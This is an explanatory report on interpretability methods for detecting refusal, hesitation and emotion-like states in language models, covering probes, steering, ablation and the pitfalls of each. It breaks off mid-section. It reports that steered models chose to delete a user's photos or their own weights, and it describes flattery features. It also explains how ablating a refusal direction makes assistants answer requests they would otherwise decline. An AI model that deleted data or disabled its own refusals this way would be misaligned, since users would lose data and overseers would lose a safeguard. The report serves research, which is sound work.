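# Detecting internal states in large language models: refusal, hesitation and how to look for them

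## How a language model computes and what can be read from it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their replies this way, including refusals. If a user asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, for example, the reply may begin "I can't help with that."

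A language model does billions of multiplications on a request before it produces the first word of its reply, and anyone who has the model's files can record the intermediate numbers. Researchers ask whether anything in those numbers amounts to a decision to decline, and they ask the same about hesitation and states that resemble emotions. These questions concern the model's arithmetic, and whether it feels anything is a separate question.

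### From text to activations

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

For each token the model looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a change and adds it on:

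new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added, and it does no processing itself. What one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

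The two outputs in the formula do different jobs. Attention copies information between tokens, and only in one direction: a token's vector can take in material from the tokens before it, never from those after. The feed-forward part, which papers often call the MLP, works on one token's vector at a time. (In mixture-of-experts models it consists of many sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few.)

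In this report, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Even so, a 50-token request produces 1,600 activations, or about 6.5 million numbers.

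The individual numbers in these vectors mean little, because one could rotate the whole space of vectors, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour from different numbers. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of entries that rise and fall together with some concept. This approach rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out. According to this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, the length along the direction gives the concept's intensity, and several concepts combine by addition. The strong version applies to all concepts, but the methods below need only the weak version, which applies to some, provided that the concept under study is one of them.

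After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a stored vector for each entry in the vocabulary, which gives each entry a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software uses these to draw the next token at random. The model and the prompt normally determine everything before that draw, apart from small numerical differences that depend on how the servers run the model. An assistant can therefore decline a request in one run and answer it in the next, even though the activations before the first word were the same. For a borderline request, a researcher reading those activations could find at most a tendency to decline.

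### Base models and assistants

Developers train a model in two stages. The first is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. This produces a base model, which has no particular tendency to help or to decline. When given a question about a neighbour's email account, it continues the document, perhaps with more questions of the same kind or a sarcastic forum reply.

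Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compare this to an author writing a character in a novel. On this view, both stages shape how an assistant declines requests. The habit comes from post-training, but the pre-training text already contained many examples of people refusing and explaining why. Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it can help separate what post-training added from what was there before.

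Post-training also introduces a fixed format, the chat template, in which marker tokens open and close the user's turn and then open the assistant's turn. The model still processes the conversation as one long document, and its reply is the text it generates after the last marker.

### Where to look

Most studies of refusal use only a few of the 1,600 activations in the example, usually those of the last token before the reply. Kulumba and colleagues explain that this position is the only one with access to the whole input, because attention runs only backwards, and that its scores determine the next token. If the model has combined the request, the system's instructions and the earlier conversation into anything like a verdict, this is the natural place to look for it.

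*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) notes that a reply that opens with "Unfortunately" is heading for a non-answer, while one that opens with a confident "The" is heading for a committed claim. The computation that selects the first word therefore has to distinguish between these two kinds of reply, at least roughly.

The chat template has a further advantage. The last token before the reply is part of the template, so it is the same token whether the user asked about burglary or banana bread. Any difference between two activations there must have come from the rest of the prompt, by way of attention. (Prompts of different lengths also put the token at different positions, which can leave a trace of its own.)

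Researchers take readings at different tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues use the colon after the word "Assistant". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, consider every template token that follows the user's instruction and choose among them by testing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last token in one model and the fifth from the end in another. When a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, the last token before the reply comes after that reasoning, which may already state the decision. A researcher who wants to detect the decision before it is written therefore has to take the reading before the reasoning starts.

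The choice of layer also matters. If the layer is too early, attention has not yet gathered the request. Before the first layer, the vector of a template token contains nothing about it. In the final layers, the activation mostly represents the next token. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a paper on arithmetic in language models, therefore stops short of these layers, where its readings would reflect the output of the computation rather than the computation itself. A reading from the last layer of an assistant might likewise show only that the next token is "I" or "Sorry". Sofroniew and colleagues mostly work about two-thirds of the way through the model.

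### Reading an activation

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the operations. Suppose a researcher gives an assistant a hundred requests that it declines and a hundred that it answers, and records the activation at the same layer and token each time. The activations average (3, 1, 0) for the declined requests and (1, 1, 0) for the answered ones.

The simplest way to get a direction is the difference in means. Subtract one average from the other, then scale the result to length 1:

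d = mean(declined) − mean(answered),  r = d / |d|

Here d is (2, 0, 0) and r is (1, 0, 0). A new request produces the activation (2.6, 4, 1). Its projection, which measures how far it points along r, is the sum of the products of matching entries: 2.6 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 2.6. The two averages project to 3 and 1, so the midpoint is 2. Because 2.6 is above the midpoint, the researcher classes the request as declined before the model writes any of its reply.

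The 4 in the middle is the largest number in the activation, but it did not affect the result because both groups had the same average there. It might reflect the subject of the request, or the language. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) states more generally that the difference between the groups' averages approximately isolates a concept when everything else has similar means in the two groups. Suppose instead that the declined requests had mostly been about chemistry and averaged (3, 3, 0). The direction would be (0.71, 0.71, 0), with a midpoint of 2.83. A harmless chemistry question at (1, 4, 0) would then score 3.54 and count as declined.

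How the prompts are grouped also determines what the direction can represent. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions to find what they call the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compared prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. The two groupings overlap heavily but are not the same.

Some papers report the cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the activation's length, instead of the projection itself. This can reverse a result. In the toy example, the declined average has a cosine of 0.95 with r and the answered average has 0.71. The new activation has only 0.53, because the irrelevant 4 adds to its length. Its projection places it with the declined requests, but its cosine makes it look less like them than a typical answered request does.

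A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead of computing it from two averages. In the usual form, logistic regression, it gives a probability:

p(declined) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w · h is the same sum of products as before, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and the researcher then checks the probe on examples held back from training. With w = (4, 0, 0) and b = −8, the activation (2.6, 4, 1) gets a probability of 0.92. A probe can use patterns that averages miss, such as two entries that are informative only in combination. But with thousands of entries and perhaps a few hundred examples, it can also fit chance patterns in the data.

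Many studies use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a direction or a probe sorts cases. For refusal, it is the chance that a randomly chosen declined request has a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three declined requests score 3.4, 2.6 and 1.8, and three answered ones score 1.9, 1.2 and 0.5, the declined request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 1.8 against 1.9. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. Because it is calculated without a cut-off, the AUROC is useful for comparing methods but doesn't show where to set one.

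### Changing an activation

Projections and probes don't change the model. To test whether a direction affects the reply, researchers change activations while the model runs, and the remaining layers compute from the changed values.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + α r

The number α sets the strength, which *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tunes by experiment. Adding 2 × (1, 0, 0) to a typical answered request at (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 1, 0), the average of the declined requests. If the direction has the effect its label implies, the assistant should now decline something it would otherwise have answered. A strength of 2 is meaningful only relative to the length of the activations, which differs between models and between layers of one model. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore state strengths as a fraction of the average activation length at the layer they are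 changing.

Ablation removes whatever the activation has along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

Ablation changes the activation (2.6, 4, 1) to (0, 4, 1). If the model was using the direction to decline, it should now decline less often. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write the same component back in, whereas they steer at only one layer. In the toy example, ablation sets the projection to 0, but answered requests average 1, so the altered activation lies past the typical answered request, farther from the declined ones. This may or may not matter, depending on the model.

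### Splitting an activation into features

All four operations require a researcher to start with a concept and examples sorted by it. A sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled activations. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features, each with its own direction and strength, and it is trained to rebuild the original activation accurately while using few features. It has many more features available than the activation has entries (one autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million), because a model can apparently pack more concepts into its vectors than the vectors have dimensions, so long as only a few are present at a time. In the toy example, an autoencoder might rewrite (2.6, 4, 1) as 2.6 × (1, 0, 0) plus 4.12 × (0, 0.97, 0.24), with every other feature at zero. People, or other language models, then look at the texts in which each feature is strong and label it, perhaps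 "declining" for one and "chemistry" for the other. The rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original. Sharkey and colleagues also note that the features depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder, and that there may be no single feature for the concept a researcher is looking for.

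## What counts as an internal state

A researcher who interprets a projection of 2.6 as showing that "the model was set to decline" is making a claim about what the projection does in the computation. That claim can be false even if the projection predicts every refusal.

An internal state is a condition of the model's computation that meets three requirements. First, it carries information that a probe or a direction can recover. Second, the model uses that information, so altering it inside the model changes behaviour in the predicted way. Third, the state plays the role its name implies. For example, suppose a direction is strongly active when users ask about explosives, and ablating it makes the assistant answer them. If the direction is only weakly active when the assistant declines because a file is missing, "set to decline" is the wrong name for the state, and "recognises a dangerous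 request" may be a better one.

The literature uses "internal state" to mean at least four different things. Sometimes it means only that information is present, as smoke carries information about fire, an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). An activation carries information about a request's length, language and topic whether or not any later layer uses it. A narrower meaning covers only information that the model uses.

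"Internal state" can also mean a condition that the model can report. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. An assistant that writes "I'm reluctant to do this" only because people often write that in similar situations would fail this test, even if the sentence were true. What a model reports can also differ from what it acts on. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), telling smaller models a rate changed the estimates they stated but not how they continued, while showing them a record changed how they continued but not their estimates. Larger models' estimates and continuations agreed more closely.

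Finally, in everyday speech, states such as fear and reluctance are things a person feels. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection* avoids the term "mental states", which people commonly associate with consciousness, and uses "internal states" instead. A state can meet the three requirements above without the model reporting or feeling it.

### Representing a concept and being in the state it names

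A novelist who describes a woman trapped in a burning house has to represent fear. This representation affects the text, in which the woman's hands shake and she miscounts the stairs. But the novelist stays at the desk and is not in a state of fear, because the fear controls only the character's behavior.

A thermostat set to 70 degrees in a room at 60 meets all three requirements for a state of "calling for heat": its sensor carries information about the room, the switch depends on the sensor, and the boiler comes on. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, grants that such a device has representations and goals in a sense that does not require a mind. Yet it has no concept of heat. Chalmers makes a similar point about a sparse-autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. A model can be sycophantic without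 having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a disposition rather than a concept.

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) looked for a pain direction in 25 language models, using stimuli such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports that this direction separates descriptions of painful situations from matched controls. This result alone puts the model in the same position as the novelist, because it needs some representation of pain to continue the sentence well. A pain-like state of the model's own would have to govern what the model does in tasks that are not about anyone's pain. *The Pain Axis* looked for this too, and reports that models steered with the direction chose actions that deleted a user's photos or the model's own weights. This is evidence about the models' behavior, but it is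 less clear that whatever produced the behavior should be called pain.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one set of emotion directions for whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other party. These sets are not tied to the Assistant, and the model also uses them when the speakers are "Person 1" and "Person 2". This is what one would expect if the model writes characters as a novelist does. But a novelist has a life apart from the character, whereas the Assistant's words are the reply that the user receives, and its written commands take effect if it has access to tools. A representation of the Assistant's desperation can therefore drive the model's behavior in a way that a representation of the user's desperation need not, so a researcher has to establish whose state an activation represents.

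Similarly, a model can represent refusal without refusing. If a user writes "The bank declined my loan application, what should I do?", the model has good reason to represent declining, but it will presumably help. Even an instruction to avoid a concept can lead a model to represent it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes telling Claude Opus 4.1 not to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence. The model represented aquariums much less than when told to think about them, but still slightly above zero. A system prompt that forbids refusals might likewise raise a "refusal" reading a little.

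### States that last and states recomputed at each token

Biologists usually use "internal state" to mean something lasting. *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (2025) describes an animal's drives, such as hunger, and its representation of its own history as a persistent internal state. For example, a hungry animal stays hungry while it looks at something other than food.

A transformer starts each new token's vector afresh instead of continuing from the final vector of the previous token. If an assistant is reluctant at token 400, the reluctance will be missing at token 401 unless the model's layers produce it again. *Thinking Machines* (2025) therefore describes language models as having a latent state in their activations but no persistent working memory.

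Attention makes this distinction less clear. The vectors that attention retrieves from an earlier token stay fixed for as long as that token remains in the conversation, so whatever the model computed at token 400 is still available at token 900. Reluctance could therefore be absent from the activations at most tokens and return wherever it is relevant to the next word.

A condition that seems to last through a conversation might be active at every token, or the model might store it at one token and recall it later, or recompute it from the text each time. To help distinguish recall from recomputation, researchers can change the activations at the early token, keep the text the same, and check whether later behaviour changes. If it does, the model was relying on the stored result. If it doesn't, the model may still have stored copies at other tokens.

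Sofroniew and colleagues looked for an emotional state that is active at every token. They trained a probe on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the topic. On held-out dialogues, the probe chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it over ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content, and the researchers suspected that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues. They suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model may represent it nonlinearly or hold it in the stored vectors that attention reads. They also doubt that persistence is a fair requirement for a model that can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens.

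A state can also last as a disposition. Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given time, from dispositional ones, which are typically inactive but can become active. In a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones. An assistant trained to decline weapons requests keeps that disposition while it discusses a bread recipe, but a probe on its activations would not detect it then.

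### Published criteria for representation and belief

Philosophers have proposed stricter tests than whether a probe can decode a property from a model's activations. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* sets three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

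Harding measures information in the standard way:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property, h is the activation, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains given the activation. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be lower than H(Z | h), so the activation carries at least H(Z) minus that error in information about the property. For example, if a model declines half of all requests, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected error of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about declining. A probe with a high error does not show that the information is absent, because it may be there in a form that the probe cannot decode.

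To test whether the model uses the information, Harding would alter the activation to make that information harder to recover, leave everything else in it unchanged, and check whether the model does its task worse. Because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, Harding uses probes as proxies for them and requires the alteration to make every plausible successful probe less certain.

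Representations are supposed to explain failures as well as successes, so it matters whether a state can misrepresent. If an assistant declines to explain how to kill a computer process, a natural explanation is that it represented a harmless request as a violent one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the possibility of misrepresentation as an unnecessary criterion. It also objects to defining representation relative to one task, because that makes the resulting claims less general. Refusal adds another complication, because being set to decline is more like an intention than a judgment such as "this request is harmful", which can be true or false. The model can abandon an intention without having been wrong about anything.

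Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would make an internal representation of truth count as a belief. They propose four criteria, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence means that it is logically consistent and stays the same when a sentence is reworded. Uniformity means that the same method of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic. Use means that the model relies on it to determine its output, in the way one relies on beliefs. They consider a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant, since anything that can mark sentences as true can also mark false ones as true. They leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time.

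Coherence and uniformity apply fairly directly to declining. A reading should not flip when a user rephrases the same request, and it should work for medical questions and missing files as well as for weapons. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience. A model could track truth with a different direction for each subject, and a single probe would not reveal it. They cite some evidence that truth directions differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

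Chalmers adds that finding an active concept does not show what the system is representing. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition does not show the system's attitude towards it, because a system can believe something, want it, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. "The assistant declines" might be the model's own aim, or a prediction about another chatbot in a story it is writing. Chalmers notes that ordinary probes suit belief-like attitudes and do not obviously extend to goals. His long-term proposal is "thought logging", a system that would list an AI's propositional attitudes as they occur. In early 2025 he saw no broad and reliable technique for doing this.

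### From a successful probe to "the model is in state X"

With these criteria in hand, the inference that many papers make in one step becomes an argument with four premises:

1. A probe can recover X from the model's activations.
2. What the probe recovers is more than a restatement of the input text.
3. The model uses it.
4. Its role in the model matches the name X.

If all four hold, the model is in state X.

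**The information is decodable.** A probe may have found something that merely coincides with X in the examples. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a published truth probe whose data contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When they added negated sentences, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and training method. The probe had already passed the test Harding proposes for ruling out chance correlations, which is to succeed on unseen examples, because those examples lacked negations too. A better safeguard is to build test cases where a probe for X and a probe for a rival property would give different answers. Negation is easy to add, but it is much harder to find usable sentences that separate "true" from "true and easily verified online". Support for this premise therefore depends on which rivals a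 researcher has ruled out.

**An internal state is more than the text restated.** Stories about grief share vocabulary even if none of them contains the word "grief", so a probe might be detecting only that vocabulary. Barenholtz tested this with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. He averaged the vectors of the words in each text, ignoring their order, then looked for directions as the original studies had. The averages separated painful from control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the 25 language models. They also separated 12 emotions, in stories that didn't name them, with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. These stories were new, made with Sofroniew and colleagues' instructions because the originals are not public.

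The models did better than the word vectors, most clearly in telling pain from intense positive experiences, and Barenholtz does not conclude that they lack such states. He also points to a kind of test whose results averaged word vectors cannot explain, in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the number of milligrams of Tylenol that a user reports taking, and found that emotion readings changed with the dose. For refusal, the label is what a particular model does, and a base model and the assistant made from it can treat the same text differently. The word vectors are identical in both cases, so they also cannot explain a difference between the two models' readings.

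**The model uses the information.** *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe can succeed on information that no later layer uses. Researchers therefore intervene on activations, but one activation carries information about many things, so an edit can change more than intended. Harding gives the example of a model choosing between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about a man with some children. An edit meant to remove information about whether each noun is singular or plural might also damage the model's analysis of the sentence structure, and either change could make it choose the wrong verb form. Steering can also push an activation to values that never occur naturally, so it shows what a direction can do but not what it normally does.

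The best reply to the objection that an edit merely damaged the network is to predict a specific change in its behavior. Chalmers describes such a case in a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers edited its activations so that a probe's output for one square changed from a black tile to a white one, and the network then made moves that suited the edited board. General damage would be unlikely to produce such moves. The equivalent for refusal would be an edit that makes the assistant coherently decline a particular request without losing ability elsewhere.

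**Its role matches the name.** This is usually the weakest premise. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, accept that emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect its output, but argue that the model has only learned to represent emotion concepts. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. They see nothing comparable in a network whose structure is fixed at every step. They add that human emotions have variable neural signatures, so a consistent fear vector looks to them more like learned meaning than an emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise holds that the strongest evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

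Part of this objection can be challenged. A transformer uses its activations to compute where to direct its attention, so a change along a fear direction could in principle alter which earlier tokens the later layers read. Researchers can measure whether it narrows attention as fear does, and Goldenberg and Gross name changes in attention as one kind of evidence that would persuade them. The vector's consistency is also weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging over many stories produces a single vector however much the individual cases vary.

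The other reply is to choose a more modest name. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion, which is a smaller claim than that the model has emotions. Even a modest name can be inaccurate. The pain direction seemed to be distinct from fear, with a cosine similarity of only 0.12, but Tagliabue, Dung and Berg later showed that this was because the sentences they had subtracted to build it included fearful ones. With neutral sentences as the baseline, the similarity was 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion in general, so "distress" may be a better name than "pain". "Declining" has an advantage as a name because it implies a much smaller role than "fear" or "pain". The state has to lead the assistant to decline, whatever the reason, but it does not have to speed up decisions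 or outlast the request.

### Why this does not settle whether the model feels anything

If all four premises hold for reluctance, a researcher would know what information the model has and how the model uses it, but not whether the model feels reluctant. The thermostat meets the three requirements for an internal state, but few people think it feels cold.

Some philosophers nevertheless regard functional evidence as relevant. Functionalists hold that a state is pain because of what causes it and what it causes. On this view, a machine state that fully matched pain's role would be pain, and a partial match is some evidence of it. A weaker version of this conclusion doesn't require functionalism, because people already judge what animals feel largely by what they do. *The Pain Axis* cites a 2009 study by Mirjam Appel and Robert Elwood, who gave hermit crabs small electric shocks and found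 that the crabs left a less preferred type of shell more readily than a preferred one. Biologists take such trade-offs as evidence that the response is more than a reflex. On this argument, ignoring similar evidence from a machine would be arbitrary.

Those who deny that the evidence carries over from crabs to language models point out that a language model, unlike a crab, learned its behaviour from human descriptions of pain. It would probably produce pain-like behaviour whether or not it felt anything. Looking at activations instead of words doesn't fully answer this objection, because a model could also learn from text how to represent characters in pain internally. Others object that a language model has no body. Sofroniew and colleagues mention theorists who hold that emotions are fundamentally the result of bodily states.

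Chalmers is between these camps. He thinks the gap between any description of computation and consciousness is much wider than the gap between computation and attitudes such as belief. For a goal defined purely by its function, there may be no gap at all. He does not rule out a log of a system's conscious states, but says it might require both tools for reading computational states and a scientific theory of how those states give rise to consciousness.

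## What it takes to detect one, and how readings go wrong

A probe can easily learn to separate declined requests from answered ones almost perfectly, but it could do so for several reasons that have little to do with the model's state.

### The words give away the label

Requests that assistants decline tend to contain words such as "bomb" and "steal", and a probe can score well by picking up on those words. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, looked for this problem in the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. A classifier given only which words each instruction contained, and no activations, told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Instruction length alone gave 0.799. A high AUROC on these instructions is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects more than words, though this doesn't show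 that the refusal direction is only a word detector.

Researchers should therefore report a text-only baseline next to every probe. *Don't Ask* (2026) notes that an activation cannot contain more information about a label than the input does, so a perfect text classifier would do at least as well as any probe. But a probe that beats a simple text classifier suggests that the model has computed something that is not obvious from the words.

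In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) measured this margin on 784 factual questions, comparing cases where small models said they didn't know with cases where they made up an answer. Qwen3-1.7B declined only questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those named a year, so their wording was a strong clue. The probe still beat the best of four text baselines by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen and by 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the noise, although it reached 18 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

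Better prompts can remove the problem at its source. In a minimal pair, two prompts differ only in the words that decide the label, such as "my neighbour's email account" and "my own email account". A probe could still learn the word "neighbour", so the best pairs swap roles:

- Ann owns the account and Ben has no permission to use it. Help Ann log in.
- Ben owns the account and Ann has no permission to use it. Help Ann log in.

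*Before the Choice* (2026) studies whether models represent the consequences of an option they reject. It uses paired prompts that contain the same words the same number of times, so word counts can't distinguish them. In each prompt, one of two places on the path not taken leads to a reward and the other to a dead end. The second prompt swaps the two places, so a probe has to change its answer to get both prompts right.

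Minimal pairs can also reveal information that ordinary probes miss. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for intermediate values that models compute on the way to an answer. With up to 5,249 different questions, the best standard probe on a Qwen model scored 0.19, while minimal pairs scored 0.91. Other differences between questions can hide a small signal, and subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes most of them.

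The framing around a task affects the reading even when the task text stays the same. Noël built 36 directions for "this is a test", each from a different pair of framings around identical tasks. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for two built from different framings. The choice of framing also determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested. Adding more tasks would not fix this. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs at least nine framings, but most studies use one.

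### The probe learns the task itself

A probe is a trained model in its own right, and a flexible one can learn a task that the activations do little to support. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might count as a conjunction wherever it appeared. Grammar is no help with such labels, and a probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then defined

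selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Their accuracy on the real task was almost the same, but the network could have memorised most of what it got right. Making the network much smaller or giving it fewer training examples raised its selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

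This method needs some adaptation for probes that detect declining. If every request appears only once, a probe can't predict random labels for unseen requests, so the control score stays near 50% and every probe looks selective. The random labels have to be assigned by something that recurs across requests, such as topic. A researcher might toss a coin for each topic and label all the gardening requests "declined" and all the chemistry requests "answered". If the probe learns these labels easily, it may be relying on topic for the real labels too.

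*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Earlier activations succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well using position alone. To test for this, one control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and a second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes outperform the second control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must use some information besides position.

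Low selectivity is harder to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it leaves open whether the probe used relevant structure or something spurious. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the method's assumption that activations contain nothing useful for the control task. Its own probe scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations contain the word's identity, so a high control score may partly reflect how easily a probe can read the word from them. Selectivity is more useful for choosing between probes on the same activations than for judging the model.

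### The model does not use the information

A selective probe that predicts a property much better than the text alone does shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer, then had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

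| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92% | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 94% | 7% | 12% |

A probe could find the start of a phrase fairly well, yet removing this information did no harm. Removing part of speech did a lot of harm, and the random-direction control shows that the damage was specific to that information. Elazar and colleagues conclude from the last row that BERT uses grammatical relations, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because they had to remove 738 of the model's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much the model depended on the property.

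Ablation can also miss information the model uses, because networks often have backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two internal units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher ablates A by setting it to 0, B still produces the right output, so A seems irrelevant. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that A matters. An assistant that still declines after an ablation may have a second mechanism that makes it decline, so researchers should try adding a signal as well as removing it.

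A negative result is more convincing when the same intervention works on something else. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, copying an intermediate value from one run into another did not change the output as it would if the model used that value. Copying the final answer at the same point scored 0.90, so the method worked there. At an earlier point, copying the answer scored only 0.33, so the paper treats the negative result there as weak.

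### Steering creates conditions that never arise naturally

Because steering can push an activation to values that never occur naturally, a changed reply may show only that the push disrupted the network.

Kazei steered small models towards saying that they didn't know. In Qwen3-1.7B, adding a vector no longer than the activation itself turned most made-up answers into replies that opened like refusals, typically with "As". Only about a third of these became actual refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Typing the same opening for the model, without changing its activations, also produced refusals about a third of the time, so the direction seems to control the first words of the reply more than any decision behind them. In Gemma 2 2B, 30% to 40% of the openings became complete refusals when the vector was shorter than the activation, compared with 87% when it was longer, which is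 a less natural condition.

The basic control is to add a random direction of the same length at the same strength. If the refusal direction makes an assistant decline 70% of harmless requests and random directions of equal length make it decline 5%, the size of the added vector cannot explain the difference. But this control is easy to pass because a random direction barely overlaps with the directions the model uses. In 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically only about 0.016. A direction for an unrelated concept, such as French or cookery, is a stricter control because the model does respond to it. If the cookery direction also makes the assistant decline, the effect is probably due to general disruption of the model.

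Researchers can also base the strength on a measurement. They can record the projection on a request the model declines, then set the projection to that value on a request the model would answer. This keeps the projection within its natural range, although its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual.

### Searching widely turns up chance findings

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

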